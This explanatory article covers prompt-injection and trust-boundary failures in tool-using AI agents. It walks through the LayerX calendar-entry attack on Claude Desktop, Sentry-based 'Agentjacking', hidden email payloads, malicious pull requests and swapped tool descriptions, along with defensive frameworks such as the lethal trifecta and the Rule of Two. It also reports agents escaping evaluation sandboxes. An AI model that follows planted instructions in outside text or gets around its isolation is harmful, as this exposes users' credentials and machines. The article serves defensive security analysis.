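# Trust-boundary failures in AI agents that pass untrusted data to privileged tools

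## How a tool-using agent works and where its trust boundaries lie

A language model takes in text and produces more text. An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, the program carries it out and returns the result to the model as text, and the model proposes the next action. People use agents to write and test software, answer email, search company documents and book appointments. An agent needs outside material for this work, such as messages, web pages and bug reports. It also needs permission to act, often with all the rights of its user. This combination creates a security problem because a stranger with no account on the system can write text that the agent later takes in, and that text can change what the agent does with its user's rights.

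Most research on the problem uses the term "prompt injection". David C dates the term to 2022 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described attacks that arrive through content an application retrieves.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user makes a harmless request to find a free hour next week. A model without tools can only suggest that the user open the calendar and look. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user in this arrangement as the model's hands.

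An agent can look up information itself. The program first assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model receives at that step. The context includes instructions from the *operator* (the developer or company that set up the agent), the user's message and a list of tools. Each tool is listed with its name, a plain-language description and a schema of the arguments it accepts. The model then produces a *tool call*, a structured request containing a tool's name, such as `list_events`, and its argument values, such as two dates.

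At this point nothing has accessed the calendar. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." The program reads the tool name and the dates from the model's output, queries the calendar service and appends the week's events to the context as a tool result. It then resends the original messages, along with the model's tool call and the result. The model now responds that Wednesday from two to three is free. Because that output contains no tool call, the program leaves the loop and shows the response to the user. If the user had also asked for a booking, the model would have proposed another call, perhaps to `create_calendar_event`, the sample tool in Anthropic's *Build a tool-using agent*, and the loop would have run again.

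Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, write the cycle in symbols. The model reads the context *ctx* and emits a proposal (*t*, **a**), where *t* names a tool and **a** is its concrete arguments. The surrounding program, which they call the harness, executes the proposal and obtains an observation *o*. The context for the next step is *ctx* · *o*, the old context with the observation appended.

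The model only emits text, so only the harness can act. Whatever a tool returns stays in the context unless the harness trims it. The title of a calendar event read at the first step is still there at the fifth, when the model may be proposing an action unrelated to calendars. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an introduction for software developers, compares the context to a single document that grows as the user, model and tools each add their part. The harness marks *o* as a tool result, but the mark identifies the tool that returned the text, not who wrote it, and a calendar tool returns both the user's own appointments and invitations from strangers.

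The model also receives only a tool's schema and results, never its code, as Anthropic explains. The developer's own program runs most tools, but Anthropic's servers run web search and a few others. Those calls have usually finished by the time the developer's program receives them, so a check built into that program would come too late to stop them.

### Connectors, and whose rights a tool runs with

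A *connector* links an agent to one service or to the local machine. Many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 and whose latest version dates from July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user runs, such as a code editor, and it contains a separate client to communicate with each server. Each server offers tools for one purpose, such as working with files, a database or an outside service, and may run on the user's machine or remotely.

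When the agent starts work, the host collects the servers' tool descriptions and gives them to the model. When the model proposes a call, the client sends the tool's name and arguments to the right server and returns the result. The specification's example is a weather tool that takes the argument "New York" and returns a short text giving the temperature and cloud cover. A mail server can return a stranger's message in the same kind of text field.

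The protocol is designed to protect servers from one another. A server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the full history stays with the host. However, the host combines what the servers return into the context of one model, so their outputs are not kept apart.

The Model Context Protocol's general principles require that users explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations. Its chapter on tool calls, *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them automatically. The chapter only recommends that a human be able to deny calls, and the protocol does not prescribe how users take part. Whether anyone sees a call before it runs therefore depends on the people who build the host.

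The model has no account or permissions of its own, so every tool runs with someone else's. On a local machine, these are normally the user's. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, works on the user's computer (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*), and the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises client makers to warn people that local MCP servers run with the same privileges as the client. A remote service works from an access token, a credential that the user granted earlier and that covers certain operations. The same guidance warns against tokens that cover all files or all administrative functions, since anyone who obtains one can reach resources unrelated to the original task.

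In either case, the operating system or remote service checks whether the *user* may do what the request asks, but it cannot tell whether the request was the user's idea. Bouras and colleagues call this *ambient authority*, meaning that naming a file or command is enough to act on it. The model only has to supply the name because the harness supplies the rights.

### Where the boundaries run

A *trust boundary* is a line in a system that data or requests should not cross unchecked, because the two sides deserve different levels of trust. One example is the point where a stranger's calendar invitation enters the agent's context. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) lists seven such boundaries in agent systems: between user and agent, outside content and agent, planning and execution, agent and tool, running tool and host machine, stored memory and later sessions, and around the supply chain of components.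 An attack through planted text must cross at least two of them, first when the text enters with outside content and again when the program carries out a proposed action.

The user and the operator are both trusted, but not equally. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives instructions from OpenAI, developers and users different levels of authority, and the model should follow the higher level when they conflict. For coding agents, Bouras and colleagues treat the user's request, the developer's system prompt (the standing instructions) and the user's private settings as trusted. Everything that comes from the working repository or a command's output is untrusted, including configuration files in the project folder. These files are untrusted even when they are on the user's own disk, because any contributor to the project can change them.

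An *untrusted source* is any place the agent reads from where someone other than its user or operator can write. One example is a calendar that accepts invitations from anybody, and researchers have built an attack that starts from the description of a calendar event. A post by the Model Context Protocol's maintainers on how tools should describe their own behavior recommends, as a precaution, treating anything that counts as external to a tool as a possible source of untrusted content (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

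Tools are harder to place because data crosses the boundary between model and tool in both directions. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) notes that the model's plans go out as calls, and the responses come back and influence what it does next. Researchers differ on how far to trust the tools themselves. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) treats the connector and the service behind it as trusted, but the text that tools return as untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities and security firms, generally leaves both tools and their outputs outside the trusted part of the system. The disagreement matters less than it might seem for planted text, because even an uncompromised mail connector that works correctly will deliver whatever text a stranger sends.

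Tools also differ in what they can damage. A *privileged tool* is one that can do serious harm, such as a tool that runs commands, writes files, makes payments or sends data out. The command line is the broadest of these. Bouras and colleagues note that an unrestricted command can reach the network, read secrets or install packages, all with the user's privileges.

*Indirect prompt injection* means planting text in material an agent will read so that the agent acts on it as an instruction. The attacker needs no access to the agent. In David C's example, a recruiter's system scores CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a sentence addressed to the model in their CV, and the system approves the candidate because of it. The system is a *confused deputy*, an older security term for a program with legitimate authority that a less privileged party tricks into misusing that authority.

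### Why many researchers distrust the model itself

The model sits between the trusted request and the untrusted material. Although people bought it to do the work, much of the security literature treats it as untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares it to a process on a computer, because an operating system has to handle whatever requests arrive, including those of a hostile program. The paper argues that the *trusted computing base*, the parts on whose correct operation security depends, should likewise exclude the model and contain the isolation mechanisms, the policy that defines which actions are permissible, and a component that checks each action against that policy before the action runs.

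Current models do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, as David C stresses. Once untrusted text is in the context, it may influence any later output, and nobody can tell from the output alone whether it did. Bouras and colleagues therefore treat every tool call as an untrusted request, whatever the model read before making it.

Another reason to put checks outside the model is the poor record of defenses inside it. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, attackers repeatedly evaded model-based defenses for image classifiers, and they have kept succeeding against language models without substantially more effort. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past such defenses. The case for outside checks does not depend on that conjecture, since even a defense that fails occasionally is weak protection for a tool that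 can delete files.

Distrusting the agent also guards against harm that no attacker caused. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* assumes that an agent may propose any call it can express, whether because of an attack, a model failure or the ordinary pursuit of its task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which agents in internal evaluations, with some model-level safeguards reduced, got around their isolation and compromised systems at both companies. A check at the point of action does not need to determine why the agent proposed the call.

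*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attack routes into agent systems, draws the trust boundary slightly differently. It calls the model an "untrusted code generator" whose outputs need validation, but it also lists the core model weights and the system prompt in the trusted computing base. These statements are compatible because the survey defines that base as every component whose compromise would undermine the system. They also describe common practice fairly well, since an agent with few outside checks depends on the model's behavior for its safety, whether or not its designers intended this.

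Training the model to rank instructions, as OpenAI's scheme of authority levels requires, is still useful. Even the position paper, which objects to relying on the model alone for security, accepts that a more robust model reduces the burden on the other defenses. The paper also concedes that the alternative, enforcing a policy with checks, requires a policy that is hard to write. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs at installation. An agent gets a new task with each sentence the user types, and a person or system has to turn that sentence into a policy. If the policy misses what the user meant, a check can enforce it perfectly and still permit the wrong action.

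### A working definition of the failure

Bouras and colleagues open with a scenario in which a developer asks a coding agent to fix failing tests. An attacker, who either contributes to the project or has compromised a package it depends on, has planted a test file that prints what looks like an official notice about a changed signing key. The agent runs the tests as asked, reads the output, and writes the attacker's key into the source code. Once that change is in place, the attacker can forge login tokens. No program malfunctioned. The test runner printed the file's output, the editing tool wrote the text it received, and the operating system permitted a write that the developer's account was allowed to make.

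As a working definition, a trust-boundary failure occurs when text from a low-trust source causes an agent to take a privileged action that neither the user nor the operator authorized.

The CV example falls outside this definition if the system only prints a score, because the hidden sentence corrupts an answer but no privileged tool runs. It falls inside if the system also sends interview invitations automatically. A proposed call that a check blocks before execution does not qualify, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise does not count blocked prohibited actions as security violations. Experiments that count attempted calls therefore include cases outside this definition. An agent that deletes the wrong folder because the model misread its user has failed in a different way, since no outsider's text caused the deletion.

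"Authorized" is the hardest word in the definition to apply. Outside text should influence an agent. To find a free hour, the agent has to take other people's invitations into account, and if the user also wants a booking, those invitations should help determine the start time in the tool call. An action is authorized if the user's request covers it, as it does when the user asks for a booking and the agent makes one. It is less clear whether the request covers writing to another guest to propose moving a meeting when the week is full. Some users would expect that and others would be appalled, and "find me a free hour next week" does not settle who is right.

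## How harmless tools combine into a dangerous chain

A request to find a free hour leaves some doubt about what the user has authorized. On 9 February 2026, the browser-security company LayerX published a test that began with a much vaguer request. *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes how that request led to the user's computer running code chosen by an outsider. Neither of the two connectors involved was malicious, and both did what their makers intended.

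### From a calendar entry to a running program

The test used Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app for its Claude models. Users can add Desktop Extensions, which are MCP servers that install with one click from Anthropic's marketplace. One connector in the test read Google Calendar, and another, Desktop Commander, ran commands on the local machine.

The user asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and then "take care of it for me". Claude called the calendar connector, which returned an entry that the researchers had written, acting as the attacker. The entry's title suggested ordinary task management, and its description openly set out a job in plain language. A real attacker could send such an entry as an invitation.

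The user had not mentioned code or the command line, but the model's context now contained a task and a tool that could carry it out. The model proposed calls to Desktop Commander, which downloaded a code project from an online repository and ran its build file. Building a project executes whatever commands its author put in that file. Whoever wrote the calendar entry could therefore run commands of their choice on the user's machine, which is called *remote code execution*. LayerX reports that Claude Desktop never asked the user to confirm anything.

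LayerX calls the attack reliable but doesn't report the number of attempts or the model version. It also argues that a human assistant would have read the request as asking to resolve scheduling conflicts. That seems right for most users. Someone who says "take care of it" may well want the agent to act on what the calendar contains, but hardly anyone means for it to run software chosen by the sender of an invitation.

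### What LayerX and Anthropic each get right

LayerX says the flaw affects more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions. This chain needs both a connector that reads outsiders' text and one that runs commands, but LayerX does not say how many of those users had installed both. The company rated the flaw 10 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale. Its principal security researcher, Roy Paz, assigned that score himself, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. Geordie, a security vendor, puts the severity at 7.6 to 8.0 in *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability*, because the victim must first set up both connectors and then ask the agent to act.

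The report's main technical complaint is that Desktop Extensions, unlike ordinary browser extensions, run without a *sandbox*, an enclosure that limits what a program can reach. LayerX found that they can therefore read any of the user's files, use stored credentials and change system settings. According to a news summary, *Claude add-on turns Google Calendar into malware courier*, the extensions are marketed as sandboxed, a claim Paz disputes.

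Anthropic declined to fix the problem, saying it "falls outside our current threat model", the set of attacks the product is supposed to resist. It described Claude Desktop's MCP support as a local development tool whose users choose which servers to run and what permissions to give them. A spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine that the victim in LayerX's scenario must have installed these tools intentionally and allowed them to run without prompts. Anthropic advises users to be as cautious with these tools as with any third-party software.

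Anthropic is right about the conditions. Geordie points out that a default installation of Claude Desktop cannot execute code. The calendar connector stays off until the user enables it and signs in to Google, and Desktop Commander is a separate installation. LayerX's label "zero-click" means the victim does not have to click on anything the attacker sent, but they still have to configure the agent and type a request.

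The comparison with third-party software is weaker because an ordinary program for running commands takes them from its user. Once an agent connects that program to a calendar, anyone who can send an invitation may be able to supply the commands. The user agreed to the calendar reader and the command tool, but neither decision clearly covered passing a stranger's text from one to the other.

CSO Online's *Anthropic's DXT poses "critical RCE vulnerability" by running with full system privileges* (2026) includes comments from outside experts who disagreed about who was at fault. Roy Ben Alta, who runs the AI company Oakie.ai, said that agents exist to chain actions together, so the remedy is for companies to control how they deploy them. Rock Lambros, who runs the security firm RockCyber, replied in effect that Anthropic had already built sandboxing for its coding agent, Claude Code, and then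 released Desktop Extensions without it.

Paz also told CSO Online that he had compared Claude Desktop with Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. He said those agents asked for permission before going beyond the user's explicit instruction, while Claude Desktop did not. If so, the missing confirmation was a design choice that other companies had avoided. But Anthropic's statement implies that Claude Desktop can ask too and that the user in this scenario had turned the prompts off, so settings may explain some of the difference Paz saw.

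Geordie considers three ways to fix the problem inside the product and finds difficulties with each. Stopping the agent from chaining tools by itself would remove the main reason to use it. Separating the privileges of different connectors would break legitimate work that requires acting on outside data. Nobody yet knows how to make the model immune to planted instructions. Paz expects a full redesign to take weeks. Geordie accepts much of Anthropic's position but faults the company for making users responsible for their configuration without showing them which combinations are risky.

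### Why reviewing each tool misses the chain

The calendar case involved one source and one tool, but most working agents have several of each. Suppose an agent has *m* untrusted sources and *k* privileged tools. In a direct chain, the agent reads from one source and then calls one privileged tool. Any source can precede any tool, so there are *m* × *k* direct chains, while reviewing each component separately takes only *m* + *k* reviews.

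An agent might read email, calendars, web pages, bug reports, chat messages and shared documents, and also run commands, write files, make payments and send messages. Reviewing each of these six sources and four tools separately takes ten reviews, but there are 24 direct chains from a source to a tool. Adding another command tool takes one more review but creates six more chains, one from each source.

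This figure counts the paths to consider, many of which may be hard to exploit. It leaves out every chain with a step in between, such as reading a private file before sending a message. Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, argues that securing an agent requires considering every possible combination of its tools (the power set). A set of *n* components has 2ⁿ combinations, so the ten in this example have 1,024, not counting different call orders.

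Dividing an agent's work between two agents reduces the number of direct chains, *m* × *k*. If a company gives three of the six sources and two of the four tools to one agent and the rest to another, each agent has six direct chains. The total falls from 24 to 12 with all ten components still in use, provided that the two agents do not pass text to each other.

Approving each tool separately does not show that the chain is safe, because each review relies on an assumption about the tool's input. Someone reviewing the calendar connector might reason that a false entry can at worst show the user a false appointment. Someone reviewing Desktop Commander might accept its power because the commands come from the user. Both conclusions are reasonable for the tool alone. Once the calendar is connected, commands can come from someone other than the user, but Desktop Commander's code hasn't changed,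 so nothing prompts its reviewer to look at it again.

Vendors nevertheless recommend this kind of review. In *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes an attack that the security company Zenity Labs built against Cursor, a code editor with an agent. A support email became a ticket in the developers' issue tracker, and the agent read the ticket, found an access token in the project's files and sent it out. Cursor replied that users should review each MCP server before installing it and use only servers that access trusted content. To follow that advice, a reviewer would have to know that the issue tracker, which looks like an internal system, received emails from strangers.

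### Who chooses the chain

In a conventional application, a programmer would have to write the code that passes a calendar description to the command line, and a colleague or an automated scanner could flag it. Engineers can list and test the paths through such a program, as Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* explains.

The model's output, not fixed code, determines the order of an agent's tool calls at run time, so an outsider whose text the agent has read can influence which tool it calls next. The order may also change when the user rewords a request, so one passing test is weak evidence about the next run.

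LayerX maintains that calendar data should never pass automatically to a command tool without the user's informed consent. An engineer who keeps a schedule of maintenance jobs in a calendar might give that consent so that an agent can run them. The agent would use the same sequence of tools as in the attack, but the engineer would have written the entries. A ban on combining the tools would block both. To allow the engineer's jobs and block the attack, the system needs a record of who wrote each piece of text.

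### The lethal trifecta

Since nobody can review every chain, security researchers have looked for simple rules that identify the worst combinations. The best-known comes from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, published that June. It has three conditions:

- **Access to private data.** The agent can read something an attacker would want to steal, such as the user's email or a company's source code.
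- **Exposure to untrusted content.** Text or images that an attacker controls can reach the model by some route.
- **The ability to communicate externally.** The agent can send information somewhere the attacker can see it.

If an agent reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can send data out, an attacker can use that content to make the agent collect the private data and send it away. Removing any one of these three conditions prevents this, because the attacker then can't instruct the agent, has nothing to steal or can't get the data out.

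A single connector can meet all three conditions. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues, which strangers can file, read private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that may be publicly visible. Willison describes a similar problem with the connector for Supabase, a database service. An agent reading customers' support messages could follow an attacker's instructions in one of them and copy secret tokens from another table into the support ticket, where the attacker could read them. Supabase's documentation recommends a read-only mode, which blocks this leak because the agent can no longer write to the database.

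Willison considers the ability to send data out generally the easiest condition to remove, and vendors have usually fixed reported attacks by blocking it. But finding every way data can leave is difficult. For example, loading an image from a website can send data to that site in the address of the request. *Agentic AI and Security* adds that replying to a comment may look like an internal action even when the discussion is public. Willison also warns that vendors cannot protect a user who assembles their own set of tools, since the dangerous combination may exist only on that user's machine.

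Dividing a task into stages can keep the three conditions from occurring together. *Agentic AI and Security* gives the example of a developer who needs advice from public forums to fix a bug. In one session, the agent examines the code and writes a research plan. A separate session, with access to web searches but not the code, carries out the plan and writes the results to a file. The developer reads the file before returning to the code, because it may contain text that a stranger planted on a forum.

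The trifecta correctly classifies the calendar setup as dangerous. The calendar brings in untrusted content, and Desktop Commander supplies the other two conditions because it can run commands that read files and contact the internet. But LayerX's attack did not depend on stealing anything. Once the attacker's code was running, it could just as well have deleted the user's files or changed system settings.

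The gap is clearer in a simpler agent, such as one with a read-only calendar connector and a tool that can delete files but not open them. This agent cannot read private files or send them anywhere, but a planted calendar entry could still lead it to empty a folder. Five months after proposing the trifecta, Willison acknowledged in *Prompt injection* (2025) that it covers only data theft and that attacks on agents with tools can cause worse harm.

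### Meta's Rule of Two

Willison made that concession while welcoming a broader rule from Meta. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, draws on the trifecta and on a 2019 guideline for Chromium, the browser project behind Google Chrome. Chromium's developers avoid code that combines untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's rule is that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

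- **[A]** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **[B]** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **[C]** It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent changes state when it alters something, for example by writing a file or making a booking. A new session begins with a fresh context. If a task needs all three properties in the same session, Meta says the agent should not operate autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to validate them.

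Meta gives the example of an agent that manages email. A developer can remove [A] by letting the agent read only messages from trusted senders. They can remove [B] by running the agent where it can't reach anything sensitive, such as in a test environment. To control [C], they can restrict outgoing mail to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. The agent can still send email with either control on [C], so Meta evidently treats a property as absent once it is sufficiently controlled.

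The calendar agent had all three properties: it processed entries from outsiders, had access to the user's own computer and could run commands that changed it. Meta's rule therefore required supervision. Anthropic replied that the user must have allowed the tools to run without prompts, which goes against that rule. A user who wanted to keep that permission could restrict the agent to calendar entries from trusted people or, as Geordie suggests, run it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. Geordie cautions that a virtual machine protects the computer but not the calendar or email accounts that the agent can still reach.

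Meta's diagram originally labelled every combination of two properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent with [A] and [C] could do harm without access to private data, since it acts on text from strangers and can change things. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes every sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without [B] can freely write to and communicate with other systems, but only those that do not matter to the user's security, such as systems in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

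Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection as Willison stated it. On this reading, the file-deleting agent described earlier has [B] if the folder matters to its user, so the rule applies to it. But the rule then works only if developers recognize what is sensitive. A developer who thinks of [B] only as secrets and personal data may decide that a deletion tool is harmless because it cannot read anything.

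Deciding which data to trust can be just as hard. An email from a close friend may contain a message that a stranger wrote, or may come from someone who has taken over the friend's account. For an internal coding agent, Meta proposes filtering data by its authorship history, which works only if the system has recorded that history.

Meta lists other limits of the rule. An agent that satisfies it can still give the user false information that an attacker planted, and a user may approve a dangerous action without reading the warning. The rule also fits some useful agents poorly, such as those that run in the background with nobody present to approve anything. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to established principles such as least privilege, which means giving a program only the rights its task requires.

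The limit of two applies within a session, but Meta allows an agent to change configuration partway through. The agent might browse the internet with [A] and [C], then lose the ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems. This switch must be one-way because text from the web remains in the agent's context. Since [C] also covers changes of state, an agent blocked only from communicating could still damage those systems.

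*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a more exact version of this idea in a formal model. A monitor keeps the list of tools the agent may use. By the time the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor has withdrawn every tool that planted instructions could call, and it restores them only in a new session. The paper calls this a session fence. In the calendar case, Desktop Commander would be unavailable by the time the agent opened the calendar. Restoring it when the user typed another message would be riskier, because the stranger's entry would still be in the context.

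### Searching for dangerous paths automatically

A person can apply either rule to a small agent by hand. For larger sets of tools, Invariant Labs introduced *toxic flow analysis* in July 2025. A toxic flow is a sequence of tool calls that would lead to a security violation, even if each tool works properly.

The analysis starts by mapping the agent's connectors, their tools and the systems those tools reach. Snyk explains that the software then marks where outsiders can influence the instructions, which data is sensitive and which steps cross a trust boundary. It searches the resulting graph for paths that begin with an outsider's text, pass through sensitive data and end at a tool that can send data out. It can then rank these paths by factors such as the kind of data involved and how easy they are to exploit. When a user adds a tool, the software has to repeat the search, because the new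 tool may complete a path that was harmless before.

Snyk's definition follows the lethal trifecta, so it concerns data theft. But in an example Snyk publishes, its scanner gives separate warnings for a possible data leak and a possible destructive action. The second warning covers the kind of damage the calendar attack could have caused.

Snyk's *Agent Scan* finds agents and connectors through the configuration files on a user's machine, then connects to the servers and retrieves their tool descriptions. Starting a local server runs the commands in its configuration, so by default the scanner asks for consent first. It can identify a possible attack path before anyone exploits it. But it cannot determine from descriptions alone whether a model would follow that path, and a description may omit something the tool can do.

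The evidence for toxic flow analysis is still thin. Invariant Labs and Snyk sell or promote the tool, and neither gives a measured rate of missed flows or false alarms when presenting it. In November 2025, the consultancy Thoughtworks placed the technique under "Assess" in its technology review (*Toxic flow analysis for AI*, 2025). Snyk acknowledges that finding a toxic flow does not prevent it, so a separate control has to block the calls or remove a tool. The analysis adds little when an agent has an unrestricted command tool, because every untrusted source connected to that agent then begins a dangerous path.

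## How outsiders' text reaches the agent

Any search for dangerous paths has to start with a list of the places where outsiders can write. Most of these places existed before AI agents, because software projects need bug reports and sales teams want email from people they have never met. An agent can act on the meaning of this text immediately. Before agents, the text did little damage because ordinary programs stored, sorted or displayed it without acting on its meaning, and the people who read it had to be fooled one at a time.

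### Who can write there, and at what cost

The easiest channels to use are open to anyone. Filing a bug report on a public issue tracker requires at most a free account. An attacker can also publish a web page without anyone's permission, but still needs the agent to visit it. Commenting on someone else's popular page avoids that problem.

Bug reports and web pages used to be safe for different reasons. A project's maintainers read each bug report and decided whether its suggestions made sense. A web browser displayed the words on a page and ran any code there inside a sandbox, away from the user's files. Neither protection helps when an agent reads the words and can run commands outside the sandbox. The blog post *Agentjacking* (2026) describes a test by the security company Backslash in which the code editor Cursor used a tool to collect information from an attacker's web page. Text on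 the page led Cursor to run commands that sent the user's secret keys to a remote server.

To send an email or calendar invitation, an attacker must know the recipient's address, which is rarely hard to find. Mail programs display messages without following instructions in them, so security work concentrated on attachments, links and attempts to deceive the recipient. Text that the program did not display could not deceive anyone, but it can still reach a model. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, from the security company Forcepoint, describes a laboratory test that sent ordinary emails and emails with hidden instructions through one summarizer, with the criteria for success fixed beforehand. It reports that the hidden instructions took control of the summarizer every time.

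The summarizer had no protections, so the result is weak evidence about products that filter their input. A summarizer can also only mislead its reader, but an email agent with other tools can do more damage. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* mentions a separate test in which a deceptive message led an email agent to leak the keys to an Amazon cloud account.

Contributors to a software project can write in its repository, but a maintainer normally has to accept their changes, so an attacker has to do some plausible work or take over a contributor's account. Code in a repository was never safe to run unchecked. Documentation and comments were safer before agents read them, because only people did, and reviewers had less reason to examine them closely.

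Google Cloud distinguishes repository files that *execute* from files that *instruct*. Some executing files can run commands when a developer just opens a project or starts a debugger, with or without an agent. Instructing files give the agent standing guidance about the project. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists these guidance files as a route for planted text, along with pull requests and the change history.

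On a public project, any stranger can open a pull request, and an agent that reviews pull requests reads them before a maintainer has accepted anything. According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Elad Meged of Novee Security tested this on three AI vendors' repositories, using the vendors' default settings. He planted commands in a pull request for the agent to run, and Anthropic's pipeline disclosed secrets before the stage at which a maintainer would approve or reject the request.

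An attacker can also own the whole repository and wait for someone to download it. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding agents can be tricked into installing malware* describes how Mozilla's 0din team demonstrated this with Claude Code. The researchers asked the agent to set up a project from a repository that looked clean, and the agent ran malware after a series of steps that each seemed innocuous. The attack does not require a maintainer's approval, but a developer has to be willing to try the project.

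Suppliers provide the packages and connectors that an agent uses. To insert text through them, an attacker has to get people to install something or break into an existing supplier's account. This takes more work than sending an email, but one success can reach every customer. Packages have always been dangerous because their code runs with the user's rights. Before agents, tool descriptions were harmless documentation that a programmer read in order to write code that called the tool. That code did not use the description when it ran.

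An agent's model reads tool descriptions, so a supplier's text can influence it even if the agent never uses that supplier's tool. *Agentjacking* recounts a demonstration by Invariant Labs with a connector for the messaging service WhatsApp. A second, malicious MCP server first offered a harmless tool, then changed the tool's description after the user had approved the server. The new description, which the user had not approved, led the agent to read the user's chats through the WhatsApp connector and forward them.

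### Agentjacking

In June 2026, Tenet Security, a company that sells security for AI agents, published *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent*, which describes an attack called "Agentjacking". The attack uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software so that developers can see what went wrong.

When a web page crashes in a visitor's browser, code in the page sends Sentry a report. The report includes a key, called a Data Source Name (DSN), that identifies the project. Every visitor's browser receives the key with the page, so anyone can copy it. The key lets its holder submit reports but not read them, and Sentry's documentation describes it as safe to publish. That was sensible when only developers read the reports, because the likely harm from fake ones was a cluttered error list and a few hours of wasted time.

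Tenet's researchers used a key from a public website to submit a false error report to Sentry. They made the report look as though it included Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. Later, a developer asked a coding agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues. The agent fetched the reports through Sentry's MCP server and followed the advice, using its command-line tool to download and run a software package that Tenet had published.

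The package ran with all the developer's permissions. It checked whether it could access credentials such as cloud keys and reported back to Tenet. A malicious package could have copied those credentials.

As in LayerX's calendar attack, one tool delivered the text and another ran the command. LayerX's calendar entry introduced a software task unrelated to scheduling, while Tenet's developer had asked the agent to fix errors. Running a diagnostic program is an ordinary part of that work, so the planted command looked like a step in the job. But the developer had not agreed to run a program chosen by whoever submitted the report.

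A developer who sees a false report on Sentry's dashboard may believe it, just as an agent may. A careful developer would look in the source code for where the error arose, and a coding agent with access to the code could do the same. Tenet therefore overstates the difference when it says that an agent, unlike a developer, cannot verify whether a real crash produced a report. In Tenet's tests, though, the agents ran the suggested command instead of checking.

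### What Tenet counted

Tenet found 2,388 organizations with exposed working keys, a figure repeated in many headlines. A stranger could use these keys to send each organization a false error report. According to *Agentjacking*, 71 of the organizations, about 3%, ranked among the million most popular websites. The count does not measure how many of the organizations had connected an agent to Sentry, or how many of those agents could run commands. An organization without such an agent would only have received a false error report.

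Tenet also says that more than 100 agents acted on the false reports. Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes them as assistants at more than 100 organizations, including a technology company valued at about $250 billion. This number is more informative than 2,388 because it counts outside organizations' agents that ran the package. Tenet calls the testing "controlled", which here seems to mean that its package was harmless, since not all the agents were in Tenet's laboratory.

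The reported 85% success rate is harder to interpret. The Hacker News (2026) says Tenet tested the attack against over 100 organizations and succeeded 85% of the time across several widely used assistants. On that account, there were roughly 100 targets, and about 85 attacks worked. If 100 is instead the number of agents that acted, an 85% rate implies about 118 attempts. *Agentjacking* (Callahan, 2026) applies the rate only to Claude Code.

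Another reason to doubt that the 85% describes outside organizations is that Tenet could tell an agent had run the package because the package reported back. Tenet would have received nothing if an agent read the false report and ignored it, or if no agent read it at all, so it would have struggled to count failures in those organizations. The rate more likely comes from agents that Tenet ran itself. Either way, multiplying 2,388 by 85% would not give the number of organizations an attacker could take over.

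The tests covered a useful range of conditions. Hackread reports that the technique worked with Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, on Windows and macOS and in automated cloud pipelines, where nobody may be watching. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports that agents ran the package even after being told to ignore untrusted data. All these results come from Tenet, which has a commercial interest in the problem. That doesn't justify dismissing more than 100 executions, but an independent test with a published number of attempts would be stronger evidence than the 85% figure.

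### Sentry's response

Tenet reported the attack to Sentry on 3 June. According to Tenet, Sentry acknowledged it the same day but declined to fix the underlying problem, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry did add a filter that blocks a particular piece of text from Tenet's tests. Tenet is the only public source for this response. *Agentjacking*, written in mid-June, notes that Sentry had issued no statement of its own.

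Sentry cannot keep the key secret, because every visitor's browser needs it to report a crash. It also cannot reliably tell a real report from a false one, because the sender controls what the report contains. Refusing all reports from browsers would defeat the purpose of the service. A filter for one known piece of text stops copies of Tenet's test but does little against an attacker who uses different text.

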